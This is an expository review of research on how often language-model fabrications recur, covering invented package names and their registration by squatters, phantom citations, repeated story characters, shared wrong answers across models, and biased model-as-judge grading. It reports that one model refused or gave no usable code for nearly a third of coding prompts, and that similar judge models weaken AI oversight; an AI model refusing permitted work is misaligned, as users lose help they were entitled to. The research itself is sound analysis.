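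The sampling settings may also have enlarged the upper peak. In the main experiment, the researchers generated code at a temperature of 0.7 but asked their follow-up questions about packages at 0.01, which makes a model choose its most likely token almost every time. They don't give separate settings for the repetition test. If they used the same ones, the model would nearly always list the same packages when asked about an unchanged task, but its list could change when it was asked about newly generated code. Part of the two-peaked pattern might then come from the experiment's design, and fewer names might recur all ten times at ordinary temperatures.

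### Temperature and unlikely tokens

Spracklen and colleagues tried several settings that exclude unlikely tokens, such as allowing only the five most likely tokens at each step. The rate of invented names rose slightly, by 1.16% on average, which suggests that models don't invent names mainly by picking an unlikely token by accident. This fits the upper peak in the repetition test, since a name that comes back every time must consist of likely tokens.

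Raising the temperature increased the rate of invented package names in all four models. For the OpenAI models, the increase was slight between 0 and 1 and steep between 1 and 2, where GPT-4 Turbo reached 8.9% and GPT-3.5 reached 31.8%. At the highest settings, the open-source models named more invented packages than real ones. A lower temperature reduces fabrications but should make the remaining ones more repetitive. The researchers didn't measure repetition at different temperatures, so we can't tell which temperature would make two users least likely to get the same false name.

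A model may repeat a name even if it would reject that name when asked directly. The researchers asked the four models whether names were valid Python packages, and three recognised their own invented names with more than 75% accuracy. The fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid. Having a model check its names and try again, up to five times, reduced the rate of invented names by 19% for DeepSeek and 3% for CodeLlama.

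Fine-tuning on answers that contained only real packages worked much better. It cut DeepSeek's rate from 16.14% to 2.66%, although the model's score on a coding benchmark fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. If the remaining inventions were as concentrated as before, the reduction would lower the collision probability by about 97%, because that probability is proportional to the square of the rate. But the researchers didn't test whether fine-tuning changed how often the model repeated its remaining inventions.

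### The same name from different prompts and models

In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one of the 16 models, even though several of the models belonged to the same families. Each name counts once in this figure, no matter how often it appeared, so a few widely shared names could still account for many of the false recommendations that users receive.

In April 2026, Churilov reused the earlier prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and collected 199,840 responses. Depending on the model, between 3.63% and 5.02% of package mentions were invented, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one with open weights, had the second-highest rate, 4.80%, but this was not significantly different from the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini.

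The comparison with 2024 is rough because Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements, whereas the earlier team got most of theirs by asking the models. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them. About 5% of package mentions were invented when a language model had written the prompt, compared with 2% to 3% when the prompt was a Stack Overflow question. Rates also depend on whether they are calculated per package mention or per response. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention but the lowest per response, 2.15%, because it refused or gave no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts.

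All five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript.

| | Invented by all five models | Other invented names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct names | 104 (4.6%) | 2,178 (95.4%) |
| Mentions | 2,699 (42.4%) | 3,664 (57.6%) |
| Average mentions per name | 26.0 | 1.7 |

Some of this difference follows from the definition, since a name produced by all five models must have at least five mentions. But if each shared name had been mentioned only five times, these names would have accounted for 8% of all mentions instead of 42%.

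These totals put a lower limit on how often two mentions of invented names match. If mentions were spread evenly among the names within each column of the table, two mentions picked at random from the whole collection would have about a 1 in 530 chance of matching. Any unevenness within a column would raise that chance. If all 2,282 names had been equally common, the chance would be only 1 in 2,282.

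Even one in 530 is far below the roughly even chance in the repetition test, mainly because these prompts asked for thousands of different things. Two people may well get the same false package if they ask an identical question, but rarely will if their projects are unrelated. Still, in a million responses to prompts like these, an average shared name would appear about 130 times and an average name from the rest of the list about eight times.

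The two Anthropic models' lists of invented names overlapped less than those of an average pair, so models from the same family don't necessarily make similar errors. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the most similar lists, sharing 344 of the 1,005 names that at least one of them invented. Churilov could not tell whether shared training text or similar naming habits explained the overlap.

### Correct names that looked invented

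Version 4 of Churilov's paper, from November 2026, replaces all the figures in earlier versions, which gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and 127 shared names. The earlier versions used old package lists, so they counted some newly created packages as invented. They also counted module names in correct import statements as package names and included strings that no registry would accept. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections reduced the number of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. The figure of 127 was wrong even under the old method, which gave 139 names when applied to the stored data.

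For the new version, Churilov looked up every candidate name in the live registries using two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as absent only if none of the checks found it.

Misclassified names distort measurements of recurrence more than measurements of the fabrication rate. Module names made up only 54 of the 2,299 Python candidates in the earlier versions, but 26 of the 121 that all five models shared. Models agree on module names because the names are correct, so the most repeated "fabrications" will include a disproportionate number of correct answers that the checking procedure mislabelled. Some mislabelled names may remain in the new list, because the table that matches modules to packages covers only about 1,157 common names. Churilov expects most of the remaining errors to be among names that few models produced.

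### Near misses and borrowed names

Of the 104 shared names, 54 differ by a single character from a registered package, and these account for 1,571 of the 2,699 mentions. Spracklen and colleagues had found that only 13.4% of all distinct invented Python names were within two edits of a real one, while nearly half were at least six edits away. The two results are compatible, since names that many models invent are probably more conventional than names that appear only once. The registries have also grown, so more names now closely resemble a registered one by chance.

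Another source of invented names is confusion between programming languages. In the 2024 study, 8.7% of the distinct invented Python names were the names of real JavaScript packages. Packages that had existed and later disappeared accounted for only 0.17%.

Borrowed names were more prominent in Rust, a language with much less code in models' training data. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* tested six models on 2,794 tasks and found that 22.23% of their references to crates, as Rust packages are called, matched no known crate. Nearly half of these were real parts of Rust's standard library that the models had treated as separate packages. Among the other false names that appeared more than ten times, 38.9% clearly came from elsewhere, such as Python or the Windows programming interface. Models can apparently carry over a name they have often encountered in one language to another where it doesn't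 exist.

Different models were more likely to make the same error when it involved a real part of Rust. More than one model produced 55% of the misplaced library names, but only 25% of the other false names. Some of the repetition may again come from the measurement. Five of the ten most frequent names in the Rust study look like ordinary Rust types with a stray "t" in front, which suggests a fault in the software that extracted them.

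The Rust study also compared four models at five temperature settings from 0 to 2 and found no significant effect of temperature on the rate of invented names. The security risk is less direct than in Python because a crate name in Rust source code doesn't trigger a download. The programmer or a tool must also add the crate to the project's list of dependencies.

### Invented repository owners

Models also invent web domains, GitHub accounts and plugins for automated builds. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, found examples of all three in code from four models. Most of the build plugins that the models recommended did not exist.

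The most detailed measurements of concentration concern GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. A project's address there includes both its owner's name and its own, but people often remember only the project's name. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, gave six models the names of ten recent projects and asked for a command to copy each one, repeating every request 100 times. On average, the models gave the wrong address in 92.4% of responses, compared with only 0.9% for five well-known older projects.

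In 26 of the 60 combinations of model and recent project, one address made up more than half of the responses, and in 12 it made up at least 90%. These counts include some correct answers. Without them, one false address made up more than half of the responses in 22 combinations and at least 90% in nine. At least one of those nine addresses belonged to a different, real project, so it was wrong but not fabricated.

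Other combinations produced up to 91 different addresses. The average was about 30. For one project, GPT-5.1 gave the same false address 94 times out of 100, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its most common answer only ten times. Neither model ever gave the correct owner. Two users asking about this project would therefore get the same false address at least 88% of the time from GPT-5.1 and at most 10% of the time from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

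GPT-5.1 gave the same wrong address in more than half of its responses for five of the ten projects. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for none, although both models were wrong almost every time. Ten projects is a small sample, and the user's request already supplied half of each address, which makes exact agreement more likely than it would be for a whole invented name.

### Reworded requests

Repeating one prompt does not show whether the model would invent the same package name if the prompt were worded differently. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) uses the term "prompt-agnostic errors" for wrong answers that stay largely the same when the wording changes. A comparable test for package names would phrase each of many programming tasks in several ways and check whether the same invented name came back.

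Some studies varied their prompts in ways that could help show whether models repeat the same invented names. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) combined each of a set of opening phrases with each of a set of coding tasks. Li and Gao gave their models Stack Overflow questions in four forms and found more invented packages when the prompt explicitly asked for packages. This higher rate could occur whether the models repeated the same names or produced new ones.

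Spira and colleagues come closest to a direct test, again with repository owners. They used an older version of Cursor CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a terminal, to request one project in three styles, 20 times each. With each style, 13 to 15 of the 20 responses were wrong. Every response with a usable address contained the same false one, so rewording the request did not change it. The result covers only one project and one model, Gemini 3 Flash.

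In a newer version of the assistant, error rates depended heavily on wording because it affected whether the assistant searched the web. Across nine phrasings of a request for the same project, they ranged from zero to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched when the user gave a direct command and was wrong almost every time, but when the user asked a question, it always searched and was always right. A phrasing that worked well for one model could fail for another. Two people who want the same thing might get different answers because only one of them triggered a search.

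The best evidence on whether invented package names depend on a prompt's wording is indirect. Churilov's shared names came up in response to many different prompts, so they can't depend on a single wording. But most of the names on the list appeared only once or twice, and the data don't show whether rewording the same task would have produced them again.

A user can also supply the false name. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models prompts that mentioned nonexistent packages. For ten of the twelve prompts about npm, at least 16 of the models treated the package as real. This suggests that once a fabricated name has spread through a tutorial or a colleague's code, switching to another model may not expose the mistake. The experiment didn't measure how often models invent the same name independently.

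### Do people register the invented names?

Churilov also found that 25 of the 2,282 names the models had invented in April 2026, or about 1.1%, had become real packages by early November.

On 29 April, Churilov privately sent PyPI's security team and the security company Socket the list of names that all five models had invented. The list accidentally became public the next day and stayed public for about six months, which made it possible to test whether publicity increases registrations. During that time, people registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% in each case.

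The published names were also the most common ones, which might have attracted squatters anyway. Churilov therefore compared them with names that exactly four models had invented, matching the two groups by frequency and length. This plan was fixed before the registry checks began. None of the 87 published names in the comparison became packages, and two of the 101 others did. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of publication runs from a decrease of 6.9 percentage points to an increase of 2.5.

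That is weak evidence that publication makes no difference. The test would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if publication had raised registrations from 1% to about 10.5%. The list may also have had few readers, since the only known traces are 20 downloads and one public copy. Squatters don't need a published list if they can query the models themselves.

The 1% figure is not the rate of attack either, because researchers and defenders sometimes reserve such names to keep attackers from using them, and registries can block names themselves. One of the 24 unpublished names became a package with malware, which npm removed, and another became an empty placeholder. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. The one published name led to an empty package.

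The six-month count also leaves out names that people had registered earlier. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and flagged 179 package recommendations as false. About half of these were for packages that did exist on PyPI, but the study's classifier flagged them because their metadata looked suspicious. Some may be harmless projects with names similar to better-known ones, so the figure depends on the classifier's accuracy. Churilov gives firmer evidence of past abuse. At least 23 of the names that the 2026 models suggested had once belonged to malicious packages that the registries have since removed.

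## Experiments on invented references and characters

One of the fourteen aphorisms in Chang's *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024) is "Hallucinations rarely repeat." Chang compares hallucinations to recurring nightmares, which keep their theme but unfold differently each time, and attributes the variation to the random choice of tokens.

Chang gives an example but no measurements. One model dates the Treaty of Versailles to 1921, a second model gives the correct date, 1919, and the first is then unlikely to repeat its mistake. But by then the correction is in the first model's input. If a second user asks about the treaty in a new session, the input will not include that correction, so the model could make the same mistake.

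Chang also distinguishes hallucinations from "systematic errors", which come consistently from gaps or biases in the training data. The aphorism is true by definition if we call every recurring falsehood a systematic error. If we count all fabrications as hallucinations, package names contradict it, since 43% of the invented names in Spracklen and colleagues' repetition test appeared again in all ten new responses. The aphorism could still be true of longer inventions, such as references.

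### Naser's audit of references

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models from seven developers for literature on 101 topics in four fields: structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and language processing and AI. Each topic had two requests, one for the most influential papers and one for significant advances since 2020. Each model received every request three times and had no search tool. Most of the models were small or mid-range, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

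Naser's software extracted 69,557 citations and looked for each one in CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, three databases of scholarly works. A citation could score up to 60 points for a similar title and up to 20 each for the right authors and year. Those that scored at least 80 counted as matches, and 40,529 (58.3%) did. The unmatched share ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

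Naser also asked the models to explain the same topics without citing anything, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a reference. Naser concludes that models invent references only when a prompt asks for them. The test is weak evidence for this because the instructions forbade citations.

References that appeared more than once were much more likely to match a real work:

| Where the reference appeared | Share that matched a real work |
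| --- | --- |
| In one of a model's three runs | 28.6% |
| In two or three of a model's runs | 88.9% |
| In the answers of one model | 16.5% |
| In the answers of two models | 87.4% |
| In the answers of three or more models | 95.6% |

According to Naser, a model can retrieve the same real reference in every run because that reference is in its training data, but it assembles a different invented reference each time because it has none to retrieve.

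How often a model repeats a reference may depend on how famous the work is as well as on whether it exists. The median citation count of the matched references ranged from 359 to about 1,130, depending on the model, while the typical paper in these fields had 50 to 100 citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a larger study in which GPT-4o produced 274,000 references. About 90% of the real ones were among the most cited 10% of papers in their field. A real but obscure paper might therefore appear in only one run out of three, just as an invented one would.

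### Unmatched references that were real

Many of the 29,028 unmatched references were probably not phantom references. Naser classes the 58.3% that scored between 65 and 79 as probably real. A citation with the right authors and year but only half the words of the real title, for example, would score 70. Another 31% looked like corrupted versions of real titles, 4.7% loosely resembled a real work, and 6% resembled none.

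To check the classification, Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references from each of three groups. It found all 75 of the matched references, 71 of the 75 that scored between 65 and 79, and 8 of the 75 (10.7%) that scored below 65. If those shares hold for the whole collection, about 60% of the unmatched citations refer to real works, and phantom references make up about 17% of all citations instead of 42%. These estimates rely on small samples checked by a language model.

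These distorted references complicate the finding that invented references vary from run to run. Suppose a model has learned a real title imperfectly and garbles it differently for each of three users. An audit that compares titles would record three unmatched references that each appeared once, even though all three refer to the same paper.

### The chance that another user gets the same reference

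The 88.9% in Naser's results is the chance that a repeated reference is real. To judge recurrence, we need the chance that an invented reference repeats, which Naser doesn't report but we can roughly estimate. If 28.6% of the one-off citations and 88.9% of the repeated ones matched, about half of all citations must have been repeated to give the overall match rate of 58.3%. In that case, about 13% of the unmatched citations reappeared in at least one of the other two runs, compared with about 75% of the matched ones.

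Even 13% may be too high, because some prompts gave the model a list of candidate papers and told it to choose five, and Naser's total seems to include those choices. When the models had to recall papers unaided, the unmatched share was 74.1% for recent work and 55% for influential work, and the overall 41.7% is lower than both. Models that choose from the same list of real papers will often choose the same ones, which inflates both repetition and the match rate among repeated references. If the repetition figures instead cover only unaided recall, with equal numbers of citations from the two kinds of request, only about 2% of the unmatched citations were repeated.

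Each citation could reappear in two other runs, so the chance that one more user would receive it is between half of each of these percentages and the full percentage. If one user receives an unmatched reference, the next user with the same prompt therefore has between a 1% and a 13% chance of receiving it too. For invented package names, the chance was roughly 50%.

A phantom reference with a 10% chance of appearing in any session would usually look like a one-off in a test of only three runs, but about 100 of every 1,000 users who sent that prompt would receive it.

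Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, repeated their requests more often, asking 13 models for references in 40 branches of computer science and sending each request four to twelve times. About half of the references were invalid, and a manual check of 400 of these found only eight that pointed to something real. On the researchers' measure of stability between runs, the highest average for real references was 0.58, for DeepSeek, and no model averaged more than 0.23 for invalid ones. The citations repeated most often were to well-known papers, such as the one that introduced U-Net, a neural network for analysing medical images.

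These results agree with Naser's on the direction of the difference, but a stability score of 0.23 is well above zero, so some invented references do recur.

The prompt itself may be one of the causes. Every reference that Grok 4 gave for the field of artificial intelligence was invalid, and Xu and colleagues found that most of them combined pieces of the example papers in the prompt. If a writing tool puts the same examples into a hidden prompt for all its customers, those customers could receive similar invented references.

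A reference can also reappear because it is already in the conversation. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, held three-turn conversations with a range of models and found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer came back in a later one. A model receives its own earlier answers as input, so this isn't evidence that another user would get the same reference.

Web search makes invented references much rarer. On Fan and colleagues' research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.5. If the remaining false references were as concentrated as before, which nobody has measured, the collision probability for GPT-5.2 would fall by about 95%.

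### Invented characters

When a user asks for a story, neither the facts nor the request restrict most of what the model invents. The characters show how little a model's inventions can vary even with that freedom. They are not fabrications, since the user asked for fiction.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models for *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*. They sent each of five short prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", to each model 1,000 times. At least one of eleven words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2% of them, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. The other eight words were the names Mara and Elara and six occupations, including clockmaker and librarian.

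The models shared settings more than they shared names. The table gives the number of occurrences per million words of each model's stories.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | Olmo 3 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

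Elias, a character in Gemini's stories, seldom appeared in those by Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of Claude's stories included a lighthouse, and 56% had the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Two people who ask Claude for a story therefore have at least a 31% chance of getting the same title.

News reports have exaggerated the pattern. Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named ‘Elias Thorne’?* reports that two-thirds of the stories were about Elias the lighthouse keeper. In the study, 66.6% of the stories contained the name, the place or the occupation in some combination, and only about a quarter included Elias. However, the repetition probably isn't limited to the four models. The software engineer Daniel May had noticed it earlier, and 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* reports that he got similar openings from Grok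 and DeepSeek. Several books have since listed Elias Thorne as their author.

The five prompts are so similar that the experiment is close to repeating a single prompt. Hamilton and Mimno mention similar behaviour with more complex requests, but they measured only the simple ones. Most users probably give more detail, and a request for a story about a dentist in Lagos is less likely to produce a lighthouse.

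### Where the names come from

Human writers generally use these words less often. In a collection of 272,600 stories posted on Reddit, only 50 contained the name Elias and 235 contained a lighthouse. The comparison is imperfect because the Reddit writers were responding to many different prompts. A closer comparison would use stories from thousands of people who were asked simply to write a story.

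Hamilton and Mimno searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for the source of the names. The names were rare in the web pages and books used to train the base model. They were more common in the 78,958 stories used in post-training, but only 3,053 of those, or about 4%, contained any of the eleven words. The proportion rose from 3% in the example answers for fine-tuning to 8% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning.

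Post-training seems to have magnified small differences in these data. Elara occurred 108 times per million words in the post-training stories, Elias 53 times and Mara 22 times. The order is the same in Olmo's own stories, but Elara was 7.4 times as common as Elias, up from 2, and Elias was 10.5 times as common as Mara, up from 2.4. Raising the original ratios to the power of 2.7 gives values close to the new ones. Zhang and colleagues' formula for the effect of biased ratings predicts this kind of sharpening, but three names are far too few to test it, and the formula starts from a base model's probabilities instead of word counts.

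Sharpening can't be the whole explanation. Much of the post-training fiction was fan fiction about characters from cartoons and video games, and some of it was pornographic or crude. If post-training only amplified whatever was most common, Olmo would write about those characters. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that safety training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves harmless stories about lighthouses. They present this as speculation and leave testing it to future work. One test would be to train two copies of Olmo on the same stories, include the safety examples for only one of them, and compare the names each copy invents.

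### Other open-ended answers

Stories may be an extreme case because the prompts contained so little detail. Jiang and colleagues took their requests from real conversations with chatbots. They also compared pairs of different models, whose responses had an average similarity in meaning of 0.71 to 0.82 on their measure, depending on the pair.

Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. Two Qwen models, which come from the same company, wrote the same motto for a page about self-help: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Identical phrases also appeared when the researchers reworded a request.

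It is hard to say how unusual this is. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people would also give identical answers if asked to complete the phrase "as busy as a", and that the original study included no human responses for comparison. They tried to collect some through a crowdsourcing service but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Models can repeat the same idea in different words, as they did with metaphors for time. When Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined 2,150 of the original study's responses, from 43 models, they found that 90.2% compared time to a river. If one user gets a river metaphor, another user picked at random has about a 90% chance of getting one too, whichever of those models each person uses. The comparison is ancient, so models may have learned it from people instead of converging on it through post-training.

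The prompt's wording considerably affected how narrow the answers were. Schaeffer and colleagues tested metaphors on twelve topics and found that the most common idea for a topic accounted for 48% of the answers they could classify. That share fell to about 35% when the prompt described the model as a poet known for startling imagery or told it to avoid what most models would say. However, the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase, and more answers could not be classified. For a factual question, an instruction to be unusual could replace a common falsehood with a rarer one.

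### Why some inventions repeat and others scatter

The theory predicts that a fabrication with many parts will rarely match as a whole, but its parts can still repeat often. Suppose a model invents a reference for each person who asks about repairing old masonry, and chooses each field independently. The percentages below are made up for illustration.

| Field | Chance that two users get the same value |
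| --- | --- |
| Title | 2% |
| First author | 20% |
| Journal | 50% |
| Year | 40% |
| Volume and pages | 5% |

The chance that the whole reference matches is

0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.00004

or 1 in 25,000. But the chance that at least one field matches is

1 − (0.98 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.95) ≈ 0.78

Of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 users, about 20 would have the same complete reference, about 10,000 the same title and about 250,000 the same journal. A researcher would therefore find almost no repetition if every field had to match, but would find it in about half the pairs if only the journal did.

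Real phantom references seem to draw on a narrow stock of parts. Naser found that the unmatched citations listed fewer authors than the matched ones and used "et al." less often (5% versus 22%). Xu and colleagues found that a 2025 conference paper cited a nonexistent article by Alex Brown and James Wilson in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. These names are so ordinary that a model could easily combine them again with a different title.

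In practice, a model doesn't choose the fields independently. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 false citations in papers from the same conference, all of which had several wrong fields. About a third were only partly invented. If a model starts from a distorted memory of a real paper, a match on the title makes the other fields much more likely to match. Suppose two users who get the same title have a 60% chance of getting the same first author, 90% for the journal, 80% for the year and 50% for the pages. The whole reference then matches about once in 230 pairs, over 100 times as often as with independent fields. We should therefore expect garbled versions of famous papers to recur more often than references invented from nothing.

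Package names have fewer parts, and convention often determines them, as with huggingface-cli. A character's first name is a single choice, which makes an exact match easier, but the request doesn't narrow down the thousands of possible names, so the model's training must have concentrated the probability on a few of them. Longer inventions can also repeat. "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret" is longer than most package names, but once a model has begun that title, each remaining word is easy to predict. Additional words or fields make inventions vary more only when the model has several likely options for them.

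| Output | What narrows the choice | Chance that the next user gets it too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented package name | The task and naming conventions | Roughly even |
| Unmatched reference | The topic, and sometimes a real paper | About 1% to 13% |
| Claude's most common story title | Habits from training | 56% |
| River as a metaphor for time | Human convention, perhaps also post-training | About 90% |

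These figures all concern users who send the same prompt, but they come from different models and settings. The package names came from prompts that had already failed once, and the last two rows describe the most common answer, so the table gives only a rough ranking.

An invented character can also arise from a wider range of prompts than an invented reference. A phantom reference about masonry can recur only among people who ask about masonry, whereas Elias could appear in a story on almost any subject. If models also reuse a few names when they invent an author or an expert, the same nonexistent person could turn up in references on unrelated topics, even if no complete reference repeated. An audit could test for this by comparing the author names in phantom references across fields. The comparisons of titles by Naser and by Xu and colleagues would not reveal it.

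## Experiments comparing the errors of different models

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can put the same question to a rival company's model, but if both models make the same mistake, the second answer will seem to confirm the first. To study whether different models make the same mistakes, researchers have mostly used multiple-choice tests, which give every model the same short list of wrong answers and are easy to mark by computer.

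The basic measure is how often two models choose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong. Suppose two models both miss 200 four-option questions and pick the same wrong option on 120 of them, so their agreement is 60%. If each model had picked at random, with the three wrong options equally likely, they would have matched on about 67 questions, or one in three.

The measure includes only questions that both models got wrong, so 60% is not the chance that a user who switches models will get the same false answer. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, that chance is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

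### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, applied this measure to two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, each of which publishes its models' answers to a common test. HELM's questions have four options, while most of Hugging Face's have ten, so random choice would produce fewer matches on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

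| | HELM | Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
| Agreement expected from random choice | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Pairs of models above that level | 97.5% | 100% |

A few pairs of models made almost identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed about 22% of the HELM questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave different wrong answers to only about four of them. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

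Different models can make the same errors, so asking many of them doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made their errors independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a user who asked all 15 would nearly always have received the right answer, but counting votes would not always have identified it.

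Models can agree more easily in these tests than in ordinary use, because the tests supply the wrong answers to choose from. A model that invents a package name or a reference has to produce the whole string itself. Different models can still invent the same name, as five models did with 104 names in Churilov's study, but most of the other names, and most invented references, came from only one model.

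### Company, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate how much each of several traits contributed to agreement between pairs of models. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the predicted agreement rose to about 74%.

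Among models on Hugging Face, coming from the same company added 6.6 points and having the same base architecture added 7.6, while the same increase in both models' accuracy added about 5. Switching to another company's model therefore helps somewhat, but two of the best models from rival companies may share more of their wrong answers than two mediocre models.

Models from different companies can also make more similar errors than models from the same company. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared a few models that checked claims against fixed evidence. Google's Gemma and a large Qwen model from Alibaba had the most similar errors of any two different models in the study, more similar than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. The study was too small to show how common such pairs are.

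### Questions about invented concepts

A user might also paste one model's fabrication into another model and ask about it. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment that resembles this. One model wrote a multiple-choice question about a made-up concept as if it were real, and marked one of the four options as correct. Another model then answered the question in a new session, with the options shuffled. One question asked which celestial event would herald the return of a sage in the "Zorban faith", a religion that does not exist.

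Thirteen models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families wrote 8,840 questions on 17 college subjects. Excluding refusals, the answering models chose the option marked as correct 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. In a second version, the model writing the question first wrote a textbook-style paragraph about the concept. The answering models then chose the marked option 86% of the time, even though they never saw the paragraph.

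Zhou and colleagues tested several explanations:

- Clues in the wording. Three researchers tried to work out the answers to 340 questions and scored far below the models. In the paragraph-based version, the marked option was often the longest, but always choosing the longest would not have produced a score of 86%.
- Predictable phrasing. For four open models, the researchers calculated which option was the most probable continuation of the question. Choosing that option gave the marked answer on only about a third of the questions written without a paragraph.
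- The order of the options. Keeping the original order raised scores, by as much as ten points when a model answered its own questions. But the main experiment shuffled the options, so order can't explain its results.
- Preceding text. When a model wrote five questions in a row, other models did better on the later ones. They also did better on longer questions. The researchers suggest that a model's text becomes more predictable to other models as it continues, though these are only correlations.
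- Size and instruction tuning. Older models, including one with 20 billion parameters, scored at or slightly above chance. Base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as their tuned versions, so tuning wasn't necessary.

The researchers suspect, by elimination, that the cause is the models' training text, but they could not check this because most developers had not published it. All 13 models are now old. None of them had to invent the concept it was asked about, so the experiment shows that a second model may accept the details of a fabrication, but not that it would have produced the same fabrication itself.

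Models recognised invented concepts more often when asked directly whether a paragraph described a real concept than when they could choose "the concept does not exist" as a fifth option in the test.

### Models that mark other models' answers

People also use one model to check another's work. A checker that makes the same mistake as the original model will mark the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues showed this by using each model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answer was wrong.

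Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of models in a way that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if they have nothing else in common. The researchers first calculate how often the models would choose the same option if they were independent. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option, and each question has *k* options, then

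expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)/(*k* − 1)

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

For two models with *p* = 0.7 on four-option questions, the expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 0.52. If they actually agree 64% of the time, their similarity is 0.12/0.48, or 0.25. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

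Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were often more accurate, but after controlling for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

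The researchers also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate models were more similar to one another, which would make it harder to find an independent checker as models improve.

### Switching after a false package name

*Names Can Hurt* describes a test closer to what a programmer might do. A small model, llama-3.1-8b, answered 300 requests for Python code. If a detector flagged a package name as false, the model tried again at a higher temperature, and if that also failed, the larger llama-3.3-70b took over. The larger model received 85 requests, and its code for 71 of them (84%) also contained flagged names. The two models often invented the same names, such as vectorcache and embedflow.

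That 84% probably overstates how often the larger model would independently repeat the smaller one's inventions. The researchers wrote 105 of the 300 prompts to provoke false names, and some of those prompts contained invented names, including three that the paper lists as repeated (pdfgenius, ultrarag and hyperfaiss).

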